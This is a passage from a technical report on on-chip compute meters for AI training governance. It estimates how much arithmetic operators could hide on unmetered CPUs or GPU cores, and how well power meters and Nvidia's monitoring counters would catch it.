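Whether CPUs could matter depends mostly on how low the limit is. The thresholds in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey range from 10^22 operations, where the draft treaty would begin monitoring, to 10^27, where two other proposals would ban training. The draft treaty would ban training at 10^24. The next table shows how many Xeon 6980Ps would be needed to reach some of these totals in 100 days, first at peak speed and then at the 40 trillion operations per second that Kim and colleagues measured.

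| Total operations | CPUs needed at peak | CPUs needed at 40 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 5 | 29 |
| 10^24 | 440 | 2,900 |
| 10^25 | 4,400 | 29,000 |
| 10^26 | 44,000 | 290,000 |

The estimates overstate what CPUs can do, since thousands of them would lose more time exchanging data than a benchmark on one machine does. Even so, a university or a medium-sized company could reach 10^22 without owning an accelerator. Reaching 10^26 would take a large cloud company's fleet of CPUs, and accelerators would be far easier to obtain. The question that Koopmanschap and Barten defer is therefore unimportant at today's legal thresholds but would become pressing under the stricter proposals.

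The draft treaty would also require the registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If the rule counted CPUs at their peak rates, about 30 servers with two 6980Ps each would exceed it. Rahman's analysis of the rule counts only accelerators. He rates 16 GH200s at 15.84 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, the same as 16 H100s, and lists only the GPUs' memory. The 14 trillion operations per second that each Grace CPU adds make little difference, but its memory might. Rahman recommends registering clusters by accelerator memory as well as speed, because a site with little memory cannot hold a large model. Grace's 480 billion bytes are more than three times the GPU memory he lists per GH200, and a rule limited to accelerator memory would not count them.

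Petrie and Aarne don't count the CPU's arithmetic, but they restrict its output. In their scheme, each accelerator keeps a log of its own operations and of those on every other accelerator that sent it data. The log records data from any other source, including a CPU, as external. The operator must explain this data to an auditor or accept a delay before the accelerator can use it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a delay of a few seconds might already slow down an attempt to combine workloads secretly. Delays of that length would rule out using a CPU in every step of training. Small amounts of unexplained data could pass, but the log would keep a running total.

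Delaying or auditing traffic between the CPU and GPU works best where they exchange little data. A training run mainly needs tokens from the CPU, at a few bytes each, whereas the intermediate result for one token takes about 8,000 bytes at a model width of 4,096. On a GH200, however, legitimate software may constantly move weights and optimiser data between the two chips. A delay would make this offloading useless, and an auditor would have to explain far more traffic. For such packages, it would be more practical to count the CPU's operations or assume that it always runs at its peak rate.

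### Which devices need a meter

CPUs with matrix extensions need at least an inventory entry giving their model, number and assumed clock speed, so that the verifier can add their capacity to the uncovered total. In a cluster of 25,000 H100s with two Xeon 6980Ps for every eight GPUs, the CPUs could do 1.4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at peak, or 2.2 × 10^24 at the measured rate of 40 trillion per second per CPU. The peak figure is 14 percent of the American threshold but exceeds the European one, so an honest operator close to 10^25 might object to it. Using CPUs with only vector instructions would reduce this allowance at least sixfold, and the operator would lose little if the GPUs do nearly all the work. The alternative is to meter the matrix units, but AMX instructions run inside each core, so the 6980P would need 128 protected counters. That is hard to justify unless the limit is so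 low that CPUs alone could reach it.

For the Grace and Vera CPUs, an inventory and a fixed allowance are enough, even if the small bf16 blocks double the CPUs' speed. The allowance would be under 3 percent of the matrix rate on a GH200 and under 1 percent on Nvidia's newer systems. Switches that add up gradients need neither a meter nor an allowance.

Programmable network cards do too little arithmetic to need a meter, but a verifier should still check which cards a server contains, because some also carry a GPU. Nvidia's A100X, for example, combines a BlueField-2 network processor with an A100-class GPU on one board. An inventory that listed it only as a network card would miss the GPU, including its tensor cores.

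## How much would rerouting training cost?

General-purpose cores can do more training arithmetic than any other circuits that a matrix-only meter leaves out. An operator who moved work onto them would need more time, chips and electricity, and the increase would depend on how much of the run had to go uncounted.

### Slowdown and hidden share

Let P_m be the peak rate of the metered units and e_m the fraction of that peak they achieve on a real job. Let P_u and e_u be the same quantities for the unmetered units. If the operator moves the whole job to the unmetered units, it takes longer by the slowdown factor

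S = e_m·P_m / (e_u·P_u)

When both kinds of unit achieve the same fraction of their peaks, S is the ratio of peak rates. For an A100 that trains in fp32 on its general-purpose cores instead of in fp16 on its tensor cores, S = 312 / 19.5 = 16.

An operator can also run both kinds of unit at once and split the arithmetic between them. The largest share of the total that stays out of the count without leaving either kind idle is

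e_u·P_u / (e_m·P_m + e_u·P_u) = 1 / (1 + S)

For S = 16, that share is one seventeenth, or 5.9 percent. Above it, the unmetered units finish last, so a run that hides a share f of the operations takes f·S times as long as doing the whole job on the matrix units.

### A run of 10^26 operations

Suppose an operator with 100,000 A100s wants to do 10^26 operations and achieves 40 percent of peak on whichever units it uses. Forty percent is at the upper end of what the H100 runs in *Open-sci-ref-0.02* achieved. Real training rarely comes close to peak, which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) attributes to memory effects, scheduling overhead, communication delays and program structure.

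On the tensor cores, each A100 sustains 0.4 × 312 = 125 trillion operations per second, so the cluster does 1.25 × 10^19 per second and finishes the run in about 93 days. On the general-purpose cores at fp32, each chip sustains 7.8 trillion per second, and the run takes about 1,480 days, or four years.

The table repeats the calculation for other formats and for Rubin, Nvidia's current chip. The third column shows how many chips the operator would need to finish in 93 days.

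| Units and format | Days on 100,000 chips | Chips for 93 days | Chip-hours (millions) | Electricity (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 tensor cores, fp16 | 93 | 100,000 | 223 | 89 |
| A100 general-purpose cores, fp16 | 371 | 400,000 | 890 | 356 |
| A100 general-purpose cores, fp32 | 1,484 | 1,600,000 | 3,561 | 1,425 |
| Rubin tensor cores, fp8 | 1.7 | 1,800 | 4 | 10 |
| Rubin tensor cores, fp16 | 7.2 | 7,800 | 17 | 43 |
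| Rubin general-purpose cores, fp32 | 223 | 240,000 | 534 | 1,335 |

The second row is the least certain, because few people outside Nvidia know when the A100's general-purpose cores reach 78 trillion fp16 operations per second. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Theoretical TFLOPS for FP16, BF16 and TF32 for tensor and non-tensor*, a respondent says that the rate holds "for certain use cases" and that he can say little more. He adds that the rate is hard to check because the standard matrix library now uses the tensor cores. At the general-purpose cores' bf16 rate, the job would take 742 days.

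The electricity figures assume that the chips draw full power throughout. For the A100, that is 400 watts for the GPU alone, as listed in *H100 white paper*, an online summary of Nvidia's specifications. For Rubin, it is 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the rest of the site, based on Nvidia's plan for 40,000 GPUs at a 100-megawatt site.

Prices vary by contract, so these estimates use round numbers. If an A100 costs $1 an hour including electricity, the run costs about $220 million on the tensor cores and $3.6 billion on the general-purpose cores at fp32. If a Rubin GPU costs $5 an hour, the two figures are about $90 million (at fp16) and $2.7 billion. Electricity is a small part of the cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 1,425 GWh in the third row would cost $114 million. Most of the extra cost is for the use of the chips, which could have done 16 or 31 times as much work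 in the same hours.

The penalty for avoiding the tensor cores grows with each generation. NVIDIA projects that training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as Blackwell GPUs. The fp32 rate of the general-purpose cores is only 1.6 times as high on Rubin as on Blackwell. If the projection holds, the penalty is about two and a half times as large on Rubin.

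### Measured speeds

Peak ratios can be wrong in either direction, so measured comparisons are a better guide. The cleanest come from the V100. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (Markidis, Chien and Laure, 2018) reports up to 83 trillion operations per second from its tensor cores, two thirds of their 125 trillion peak. This was seven times the speed of the general-purpose cores in fp32 and three times their speed in fp16, compared with eight and four times at peak rates. The general-purpose cores came closer to their peak than the tensor cores did, reaching about 76 percent of it in fp32 and 88 percent in fp16.

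*Modeling Deep Learning Accelerator Enabled GPUs* (2018) reports similar results for the Titan V, a workstation card with the same kind of cores. Tensor cores sped up matrix products about three to six times over fp32 and about three times over fp16. The gain also depends on the program. When Markidis and colleagues wrote their own tensor core code for many small matrix products, it reached only 4 trillion operations per second, less than the general-purpose cores can reach on large matrix products.

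On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured 247 trillion operations per second in fp16, 79 percent of the peak, and 308 trillion with 8-bit integers, 49 percent of the peak. In these tests, 8-bit integers were 1.25 times as fast as fp16, although their peak rate is twice as high.

Whole training jobs gain less from tensor cores than matrix products do. According to NVIDIA, single-precision training of various models ran two to six times faster on the A100's tensor cores in tf32 than on the V100's general-purpose cores. The peak rates differ by a factor of ten, at 156 and 15.7 trillion operations per second. Switching to fp16 made training up to twice as fast again. NVIDIA explains that memory traffic in the tf32 tests was still in fp32, and that layers without matrix products or convolutions did not speed up. The A100 also has faster memory than the V100, so some of the speedup between the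 two chips did not come from tensor cores.

These results suggest that equal achieved fractions overstate the cost of rerouting. If a job reaches 40 percent of peak on the tensor cores, the other 60 percent of the time goes on waiting for memory and the network, on element-wise steps and on other losses. Most of that time would not grow if the arithmetic moved to slower circuits. In the A100 example, with general-purpose cores at full speed during the matrix products, the run would take

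0.4 × 16 + 0.6 = 7

times as long, not 16 times. That is about 650 days. If the cores reached only 76 percent of their peak, as on the V100, the factor would be nine and the run would take 840 days. The same reasoning brings the fp16 case down from four times to between 2.2 and 2.4, and the Rubin case in fp32 from 31 times to about 13. A verifier who wants a safe estimate of how fast an operator could finish should therefore assume an achieved fraction near one for the unmetered units, whatever the metered units achieve.

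In *FTTN* (2024), a paper on the rounding behaviour of matrix units, Li, Li and colleagues state that training can take at least ten times longer without these units, a figure inside this range. They take the claim from a 2021 paper on training large language models across GPU clusters and did not test it themselves, so it is weaker evidence than the V100 measurements.

Apple's consumer chips offer a rough comparison. Before the M5, Apple's GPUs ran matrix products on their general-purpose arithmetic units, which also had to run every other instruction. The M5 has a matrix unit in each GPU core, and the *BaseRT* (2026) software, which uses these units, read prompts up to 6.4 times as fast as llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. Some of that speedup may come from other differences between the two programs. Text generation sped up less because memory bandwidth limited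 it.

Some work does not benefit from matrix units. *Can Tensor Cores Benefit Memory-Bound Kernels?* (2025) tests simple operations on long rows of numbers, where memory is the bottleneck, and finds no benefit from tensor cores, NVIDIA's matrix units. Scaling a row on a tensor core has to be written as multiplication by a matrix that is mostly zeros, which uses one eighth of the unit's 64-bit capacity on an A100. In *Multiple Double Arithmetic on NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2026), which deals with numbers of more than 64-bit precision, the tensor core step was much faster than the ordinary program, but preparing its inputs and combining its outputs made the whole process slower. Neither case resembles the large 16-bit matrix products of language model training, so they don't show that rerouting training would slow it only a little.

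Anyone repeating these measurements needs to check which cores ran the computation. Version 1.7 of PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to train models, introduced a default that let matrix products on fp32 numbers run on tensor cores in tf32. A test labelled "fp32" may therefore not have measured the general-purpose cores.

### Running both kinds of core at once

The hidden share is largest when the general-purpose cores run at full speed while the tensor cores are often idle. On an A100 with its tensor cores at 40 percent of peak, or 125 trillion operations per second, general-purpose cores at their full fp32 rate would add 19.5 trillion. The hidden share would then be 13.5 percent, compared with 5.9 percent when both run at the same fraction of peak. If the general-purpose cores ran at their full fp16 rate of 78 trillion instead, it would be 38 percent.

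An operator could not reach these figures, because the two kinds of core share several parts of the chip. On the H100, each block can start four instructions per clock cycle, each for 32 threads, and its 128 general-purpose cores need all four slots to reach their peak. Every tensor core instruction and every load from memory takes a slot away from them. A tensor core instruction keeps its unit busy for several cycles, though, so the loss may be modest. The two kinds of core also compete for reads from the registers they share.

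Memory bandwidth is a weaker constraint. A rerouted matrix product moves as many numbers per operation as the original if the program cuts the matrices into blocks of the same size. General-purpose cores working at a sixteenth of the tensor cores' rate would therefore add about 6 percent to the memory traffic, or 12 percent if the program stores its numbers in fp32 instead of a 16-bit format.

Power is a tighter limit. Kimpson and colleagues found that a matrix product on an A100 takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation in fp16, depending on the numbers involved, and up to 19.5 picojoules in fp32 on the general-purpose cores. Tensor cores at 40 percent of peak would therefore draw roughly 140 to 270 of the chip's 400 watts. The remaining power could support 6.5 to 13.5 trillion fp32 operations per second, which puts the hidden share between 5 and 10 percent.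 These estimates are a little low because the energy figures for both kinds of core include the chip's idle power, so it is counted twice. If an operator ran more hidden work than this, the chip would hit its power cap and lower its clock, which would also slow the metered work.

### Hiding a whole run, or the last few percent

The next table shows how long a run takes when the operator hides a given share of its operations, as a multiple of the time it would take on the tensor cores alone. It assumes that both kinds of core achieve the same fraction of their peak throughput and don't interfere with each other. Numbers below 1 mean the run finishes sooner, because the general-purpose cores add throughput.

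| Share hidden | A100, both in fp16 | A100, fp32 beside fp16 | Rubin, fp32 beside fp16 | Rubin, fp32 beside fp8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 34 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 16 | 31 | 135 |

Hiding a whole run is expensive on every chip in the table. It is also easy to notice, because the meters on a large cluster would show almost nothing for months or years while the operator paid for the chips. An operator with that much money could more easily buy accelerators that no verifier knows about.

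Lowering the count by a few percent would cost less. On A100s, the general-purpose cores could do 5 percent of a run while the tensor cores did the rest, and the run would finish sooner than on the tensor cores alone. The operator would need no extra chips and little extra electricity. The main cost would be writing software that divides each matrix product between the two kinds of core and keeps them synchronized.

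The gain is also small, since five percent more computation hardly changes what a model can do. The reason to hide it would be to escape the duties that begin at the threshold. A verifier can remove most of that incentive by treating readings slightly below the threshold as if they had reached it. The allowance needed depends on the chip. If tensor cores run at 40 percent of peak and general-purpose cores run at their full fp32 rate, the true total could be 16 percent above the reading on an A100, 8 percent on a Rubin training in fp16, and 2 percent on a Rubin training in fp8. If the A100's general-purpose cores could sustain their full fp16 rate, the figure would be 62 percent, about twice the European Commission's 30 percent margin for honest estimates. Older chips therefore need the widest allowance, though each also does far less arithmetic.

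### What a power meter could rule out

Rerouted arithmetic uses more energy per operation, so a verifier might look for it in electricity use. On A100s, 10^26 fp32 operations at 19.5 picojoules each would take about 540 GWh, compared with 31 to 61 GWh for the same number of fp16 operations on the tensor cores. The 1,425 GWh in the earlier table is higher because it assumes full power even while the cores wait. Li and colleagues cite a similar result for scientific computing, where matrix units gave a fourfold speedup with 80 percent less energy.

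Kimpson and colleagues studied how much hidden computation a power meter can rule out. In their setting, the operator declares some work, the verifier is confident that this work ran, and a trusted meter outside the chip measures the total energy. The verifier raises no alarm as long as the declared work could explain the total. But the same number of operations can use very different amounts of energy. Circuits use energy when their bits change, so multiplying zeros takes little energy and multiplying numbers that flip many bits takes a lot. An operator could run the declared work on numbers that need little energy and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

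Let r_hi and r_lo be the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, D the number of declared operations, r_hid the lowest energy per hidden operation, and ΔE the uncertainty about how much energy the chip uses when it does no arithmetic. The energy budget then limits the hidden operations to

((r_hi − r_lo)·D + ΔE) / r_hid

Divided by the chip's full capacity in the declared format, this becomes s·h + b. Here s = (r_hi − r_lo) / r_hid, b is the contribution of the idle energy, and h is again the declared share of capacity. The limit from peak rates, γ·(1 − h), still applies as well, with γ the ratio of the hidden format's peak to the declared one's. The first limit rises with h and the second falls, so the operator does best where they meet. At that point the hidden work is

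γ·(s + b) / (s + γ)

as a share of the declared format's capacity.

These quantities were measured on Nvidia A100s, using the chip's own energy counter. One experiment ran the same matrix product in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and type of input. The format made the largest difference to energy use, a factor of 13.5 between fp32 and 8-bit integers. The values of the numbers accounted for a factor of almost 2, and fetching them from distant memory added only 4 percent. In a second experiment, an idle chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. With errors in the counter included, the estimated uncertainty was 41.2 watts. A third experiment added more and more matrix products to a fixed ten-second window to measure the energy each extra operation used. With inputs of zero, which used the least energy, the estimated lower limits were 0.51 picojoules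 per operation for 8-bit integers and 0.76 for fp16.

With declared work in fp16 and hidden work in 8-bit integers, the formula gives 1.16, meaning the power meter could miss hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's full fp16 capacity while the declared work used 42 percent of the chip's capacity. If the hidden work must also be in fp16, the figure is 66 percent. The true worst case is probably lower, because the formula assumes every factor favors the operator at once. For a lower bound, Kimpson and colleagues built a schedule that hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

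The verifier can reduce the figure from 116 percent to 34 percent by re-running the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy, but only if it knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the chip. No deployable method exists for checking the clock speed, and without it the figure stays near 100 percent. If the verifier can also assume that the hidden work resembles a real language model in 8-bit integers, rather than multiplication by zeros, and that the chip was never cold, the figure falls to 5.9 percent.

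All the hidden work in the 116 percent case runs on the tensor cores, so a meter that covered them would record it. That leaves work on the general-purpose cores, which Kimpson and colleagues did not treat as hidden work. The first two rows of the next table are their results. The other rows are calculations, not measurements, that apply their formula to the general-purpose cores.

| Hidden work on an A100 | γ | Energy per hidden operation (pJ) | Most that a power meter could miss |
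|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers, tensor cores | 2 | 0.51 | 116% |
| fp16, tensor cores | 1 | 0.76 | 66% |
| fp32, general-purpose cores, costly numbers | 0.0625 | 19.5 | 3.3% |
| fp32, general-purpose cores, cheap numbers | 0.0625 | 10.4 | 4.4% |
| fp16, general-purpose cores | 0.25 | 4.9 (assumed) | 13% |

The 10.4 picojoules in the fourth row is the measured 19.5 divided by 1.88, the typical effect of the numbers' values on energy use. Both fp32 figures include the chip's idle power, which a running chip uses anyway, so each hidden operation adds less energy than they show and the result is somewhat higher. The result cannot exceed 6.25 percent, however little energy the operations use, because the cores cannot work any faster. A verifier can use that ceiling without a power meter.

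Nobody in this study measured the energy used by fp16 operations on the general-purpose cores. The fifth row uses an assumed value, a quarter of the fp32 figure, because the cores do four times as many fp16 operations in the same time. If the true figure were as low as on the tensor cores, the result would be 24 percent, close to the 25 percent ceiling set by the peak rates.

A power meter therefore adds little to a tensor core meter when the operator wants to hide a few percent, but it is much more useful against a whole hidden run. If the operator claims that its A100s are idle, hidden work can use only the 41.2 watts of uncertainty about idle power. At 19.5 picojoules per operation, that is enough for 2.1 trillion fp32 operations per second on each chip, and 100,000 chips would need 15 years to reach 10^26 operations. At 10.4 picojoules, they would need eight years. An operator can hide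 more by declaring other work on the tensor cores, such as running finished models for customers. In the higher-energy fp32 case, the third row of the table, the hidden work could then reach 10 trillion operations per second on each chip, and the run would take about three years.

These figures come from one model of GPU. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock speed, so they estimated its effect on energy from the physics of the circuits. They also worked with one chip at a time. A meter on a data centre's power supply would measure thousands of chips along with their cooling, which would probably widen the uncertainty about idle power. The ceiling would be lower on newer chips, but Kimpson and colleagues did not measure the energy those chips use.

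## What do the counters on today's chips see, and what do they miss?

AI accelerators already have counters for much of their activity. Programmers use them to see why a program runs slowly, and data centre operators use them to spot idle chips. Adapting these counters would probably be the cheapest way to build a compute meter. But most of them record how long a circuit was busy, and the same busy time can cover very different numbers of operations.

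### What an operator can read

Nvidia's server monitoring software, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), has one reading for the tensor cores and others for the fp64, fp32 and fp16 work of the general-purpose cores. NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines each reading as the fraction of clock cycles in which the relevant "pipe" (the route a type of instruction takes through the chip) was active. A tensor reading of 100 percent means the chip started a tensor core instruction every other cycle throughout the period.

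The full list in NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* divides tensor activity further, into "half-precision" floating-point instructions (HMMA), integer instructions (IMMA) and fp64 instructions (DFMA). It also includes a reading for the integer pipe and one for each video and JPEG decoder, although the decoders are useless for training arithmetic. None of the profiling fields covers the special-function units, the adders beside the cache or the texture units, even though the texture units could do a little training arithmetic.

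Programs can get a similar breakdown from the Nvidia Management Library (NVML). NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* lists percentages for integer work, all tensor work and four kinds of tensor instruction. The library calculates each percentage from samples taken at the start and end of a period. According to NVIDIA's *GPM Functions*, this works on chips of the H100's generation and later.

The next table sets these readings beside the nearest equivalents from three other makers.

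| Unit | Nvidia (DCGM) | AMD (developer profiler) | Google TPU (cloud monitoring) | Huawei Ascend (developer profiler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | Share of cycles: total, HMMA, IMMA, fp64 | Instructions and operations, by format | One percentage for the whole core | Share of cycles: fp16, int8 |
| General-purpose or vector units, floating point | Share of cycles: fp64, fp32, fp16 | Instructions, by type and format | Gap | Share of cycles: fp32, fp16 |
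| General-purpose or vector units, integer | Share of cycles | Instructions: 32-bit, 64-bit | Gap | Share of cycles: 32-bit |
| Special-function units | Gap | Instructions, by format | Gap | Gap |

AMD's counters come closest to what a verifier needs. On its recent Instinct accelerators, one set of counters records matrix operations directly, in units of 512, with a separate counter for each number format. For the ordinary arithmetic units, separate counters record addition, multiplication and multiply-add instructions. AMD's profiler converts these instruction counts to operations by assuming that every instruction used all 64 lanes, which overstates the work of a program that leaves some lanes idle.

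Google's "TensorCore" is a whole TPU processor core with a matrix unit, a vector unit and a small control unit, while Nvidia's tensor core is only a matrix unit. Google's monitoring service reports the operations a TensorCore did as a fraction of the most it could have done, without a breakdown by unit or format. Google's separate developer tools do give a figure for the matrix unit.

### Busy time and operations

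Estimating operations from an activity counter can give the wrong count, as a small test in Nvidia's manual shows. A load generator ran fp16 matrix products on an A100 and reported about 253 trillion operations per second, while DCGM showed the tensor cores active for 93 percent of cycles. Multiplying 93 percent by the chip's peak of 312 trillion gives 290 trillion, which is 15 percent too high. The chip was probably running at a lower clock speed than the peak rate assumes. The peak assumes 1.41 billion cycles per second, and the two figures would agree at 1.23 billion. The activity counter misses this because it reports only the fraction of cycles in which the cores are active, not how long each cycle takes.

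The European Commission's hardware formula, C = N · L · H · U, includes U, the share of peak performance that the chips achieved. An honest developer could use the tensor reading for U, and a 15 percent error would be well within the 30 percent the Commission accepts.

Readings for the general-purpose cores are harder to convert into operation counts. An addition and a multiply-add should add the same amount to the fp32 reading, although the multiply-add counts as two operations. NVIDIA also says the fp32 pipe handles integer work, so a program that only calculated memory addresses could produce a high fp32 reading without doing any floating-point arithmetic.

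The reading still gives an upper limit on the number of operations. If an A100's fp32 pipe was active 20 percent of the time, its general-purpose cores averaged at most 0.2 × 19.5 = 3.9 trillion fp32 operations per second. So DCGM covers the largest group of circuits that a tensor core meter would miss, although it does not count operations. A large job rerouted to the general-purpose cores would show up as weeks of high fp32 or fp16 activity while the tensor cores sat idle.

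Because the readings are averages, 20 percent may mean that a fifth of the chip's blocks worked all the time or that all of them worked a fifth of the time. Both cases involve the same number of active cycles, so they give the same total.

DCGM's current list also includes raw counters of active cycles, which only go up. These avoid the problem with the clock, because a verifier who knows how many operations a pipe does per cycle can multiply that by the number of active cycles, whatever speed the chip ran at. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues presented their tests of NVML in January 2026 and complained that programs could not read the raw counters behind its percentages.

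### The formats inside a matrix unit

The number of operations a matrix unit performs per cycle depends on the number format. The unit consists of several datapaths that may share some circuits, and each handles one format or a few similar ones. The table shows what a reading of 50 percent tensor activity for a day would mean on an A100 in five formats, assuming that 100 percent corresponds to the peak rate in each.

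| Format | Operations per block per cycle | Chip's peak (trillions per second) | Operations in a day at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 128 | 19.5 | 8.4 × 10^17 |
| tf32 | 1,024 | 156 | 6.7 × 10^18 |
| fp16 or bf16 | 2,048 | 312 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| 8-bit integers | 4,096 | 624 | 2.7 × 10^19 |
| 4-bit integers | 8,192 | 1,248 | 5.4 × 10^19 |

The last row is 64 times the first. To get a correct total, a meter has to count active cycles separately for each format and weight them:

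operations = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ

Here, for each format, c is the number of active cycles and r is the number of operations per cycle. DCGM's overall tensor reading gives every format the same weight. Its finer readings separate integers from floating point, so they distinguish 8-bit integers from fp16 on an A100, but not from 4-bit integers.

The gap has become more serious with the move to fp8 and 4-bit training, because none of DCGM's profiling fields distinguishes fp8 or 4-bit floating-point operations from fp16. On an H100, 40 percent tensor activity could mean 396 trillion operations per second in fp16 or 792 trillion in fp8. The difference is about three times the fp16 peak of all the chip's general-purpose cores, so mixing the formats together can cause a larger error than leaving those cores out of the meter.

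Rubin's tensor cores are about 4.4 times as fast in fp8 as in fp16, and almost nine times as fast in 4 bits. If a meter gave every tensor cycle its fp16 weight, it would record a run of 10^26 fp8 operations as 2.3 × 10^25, and the same run in 4 bits as 1.1 × 10^25. Giving every cycle the 4-bit weight would prevent these undercounts, but it would overcount honest developers' fp16 runs. A run of 2 × 10^25 fp16 operations would be recorded as 1.75 × 10^26 and appear to cross the American threshold.

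A meter could also miss a datapath altogether. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum whose title begins *What is the different between “SM: Pipe Tc Cycles Active”*, a user quotes two descriptions from Nsight Compute, Nvidia's profiler for developers. One covers a "Tensor" pipeline, which runs the familiar matrix instructions. The other covers a separate "Tensor Core" pipeline with its own instructions, which Nvidia appears to have introduced with Blackwell. Nvidia describes DCGM's overall reading as covering "any tensor pipe", which may include both, but a meter designed around the older instructions might record almost nothing on a chip that used the newer ones.

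Blackwell Ultra's specifications suggest that its general-purpose cores do most of its 8-bit integer arithmetic. If so, the chip could do a lot of 8-bit work while its integer tensor reading stays near zero, and a verifier would have to look at the integer pipe instead. The verifier would still not know how many operations each instruction represents, because one instruction may be a single addition or the eight operations of an 8-bit dot product.

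### How accurate the readings are

Published tests have mostly checked whether the readings are good enough for running a data centre. The most careful recent study, *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026), compared NVML's readings with those of Nsight Compute on a chemistry program, a linear algebra benchmark and a suite of scientific benchmarks, each running on a single GPU. On two measures, the raw readings differed from Nsight Compute's by an average of 28 and 9 percentage points. A correction reduced these differences to 2.3 points and 1 point.

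Most of the original difference came from idle time and a changing clock. A GPU slows its clock when it has nothing to do, so an idle second contains fewer cycles than a busy one and counts for less in an average over cycles. Wassermann and colleagues used separate clock-speed readings to work out how busy the chip was while a program was running. In their example, a raw reading of 30 percent becomes 44 percent. Locking the clock at one speed would also have solved the problem, but it would have used more energy or lowered performance.

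These results are encouraging for the underlying counters but provide little evidence about operation counts. The two measures appear to be the share of cycles in which a block had any work assigned to it, and how many groups of threads it held. A block counts as busy even if all its threads are waiting for memory. The tensor reading seems to depend on the clock as well, since it sometimes exceeded the reading for the whole GPU, but the comparison with Nsight Compute did not include the tensor reading. The A100 test in Nvidia's manual roughly checks tensor activity against a known load, but only in one format and on one chip.

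The Aachen group also collected readings every minute for four weeks from 208 H100s in normal use. The share of busy blocks had a correlation of 0.95 with the chips' power consumption, compared with 0.79 for the standard utilisation figure that most operators look at. This suggests that a power meter could catch a counter that had gone badly wrong.

Older Nvidia chips can't collect every reading at once. On the T4, a data-centre card from 2018, tensor and fp32 activity can be recorded together, but fp64 and fp16 are each in a separate group. If an operator asks for all four, DCGM switches between the groups and estimates each reading from samples. The V100 can't record tensor activity and the share of busy blocks together. Sampling works well for a steady training job, but a meter must also give the right total for a job that changes from moment to moment, so each unit needs a counter that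 runs continuously.

More detailed tools slow the chip down. Nsight Compute can count individual instructions, but its overhead depends heavily on the number and type of measurements, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*. It can also conflict with DCGM over the same counters, so NVIDIA advises operators to pause DCGM's collection while they use Nsight Compute. DCGM then returns blanks for every GPU that the paused service manages. A verifier would have to treat each blank hour as an hour at full speed, or ask the operator to account for it.

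### From performance counter to meter

The operator controls every step between the circuit and the report. Reading the counters requires administrator rights, which protects them from other users of a shared machine, but in a data centre the operator is the administrator. DCGM's total for a chip's energy use resets to zero whenever someone reloads the driver. The raw cycle counters only increase while they run, but NVIDIA does not specify whether they keep their values after a restart.

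Software such as DCGM already gives operators detailed information about a cluster, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it could enforce a rule, because tampering with it might take little effort. They suggest passing the counters' values to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip where programs run out of the operator's reach. That would protect the calculation and the signature on the result, but the path from the counters would also need protection so that no one could alter the values on the way.

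DCGM also does not report everything on their list of what a meter should record. It reports the bytes leaving the chip and the tensor cores' active cycles, but it gives memory traffic only as a share of cycles. Its profiling fields have no total for arithmetic operations or instructions.

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known proposal to build on existing counters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises their argument that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic over its links to other chips. A manufacturer could add logic that compares a counter with a maximum set by a licence, without having to design the counting circuits from scratch. Once the count reached the maximum, the chip would need a new licence to go on working.

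Nsight Compute can count floating-point instructions while a developer studies a program, but the H100's continuously running monitoring fields record active cycles. Enforcing a licence limit set in operations would therefore require a fixed table of weights inside the protected logic to convert cycles to operations for each format. It would also require separate cycle counts for fp8 and 4-bit work. Adding these looks like a modest change to a new chip. Adding them to chips already in use would depend on whether the hardware distinguishes the formats internally, which the public documentation does not make clear.

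Ansari thinks adapting existing counters is the cheapest way to build a meter but the weakest against a determined operator, because the counters were designed for debugging and software reads them through firmware. He suggests using them first for domestic regulation, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate, and using newer designs with a tamper-proof enclosure for agreements between states. This seems sensible, since a cooperative company has little reason to reset its counters. For fp16 training, even today's readings would be better than a guess at utilisation. For fp8 training on an H100, however, combining the same readings with the fp16 peak would give half the true total, which is outside the Commission's margin.

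Ansari's April 2026 survey found no published example of a working on-chip compute meter. He considers the idea technically plausible but in need of research and development. He cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A company that started now would reach that point between 2032 and 2034.

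## How completely must a meter cover the chip, and how could that be checked?

Complete mediation, an old computer security principle that applies to checks like a compute meter, holds that a check protects something only if every use of that thing passes through the check. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a "reference monitor", the part of a computer that decides whether a program may read or change a piece of data. It had to resist tampering, handle every access, and be small enough to analyse and test in full. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder put complete mediation on a list of design principles that engineers still use.

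For a compute meter, a "use" is any multiplication or addition, so complete mediation would mean counting every operation in every circuit, including the control processors and the adders beside the cache. A compute rule doesn't need to be that strict, because a meter that misses one operation in a thousand gives a total only 0.1 percent too low, whereas if one user in a thousand can skip a password check, that user gets access to everything behind it. A verifier can tolerate gaps as long as their combined size stays small.

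### How large a gap is acceptable

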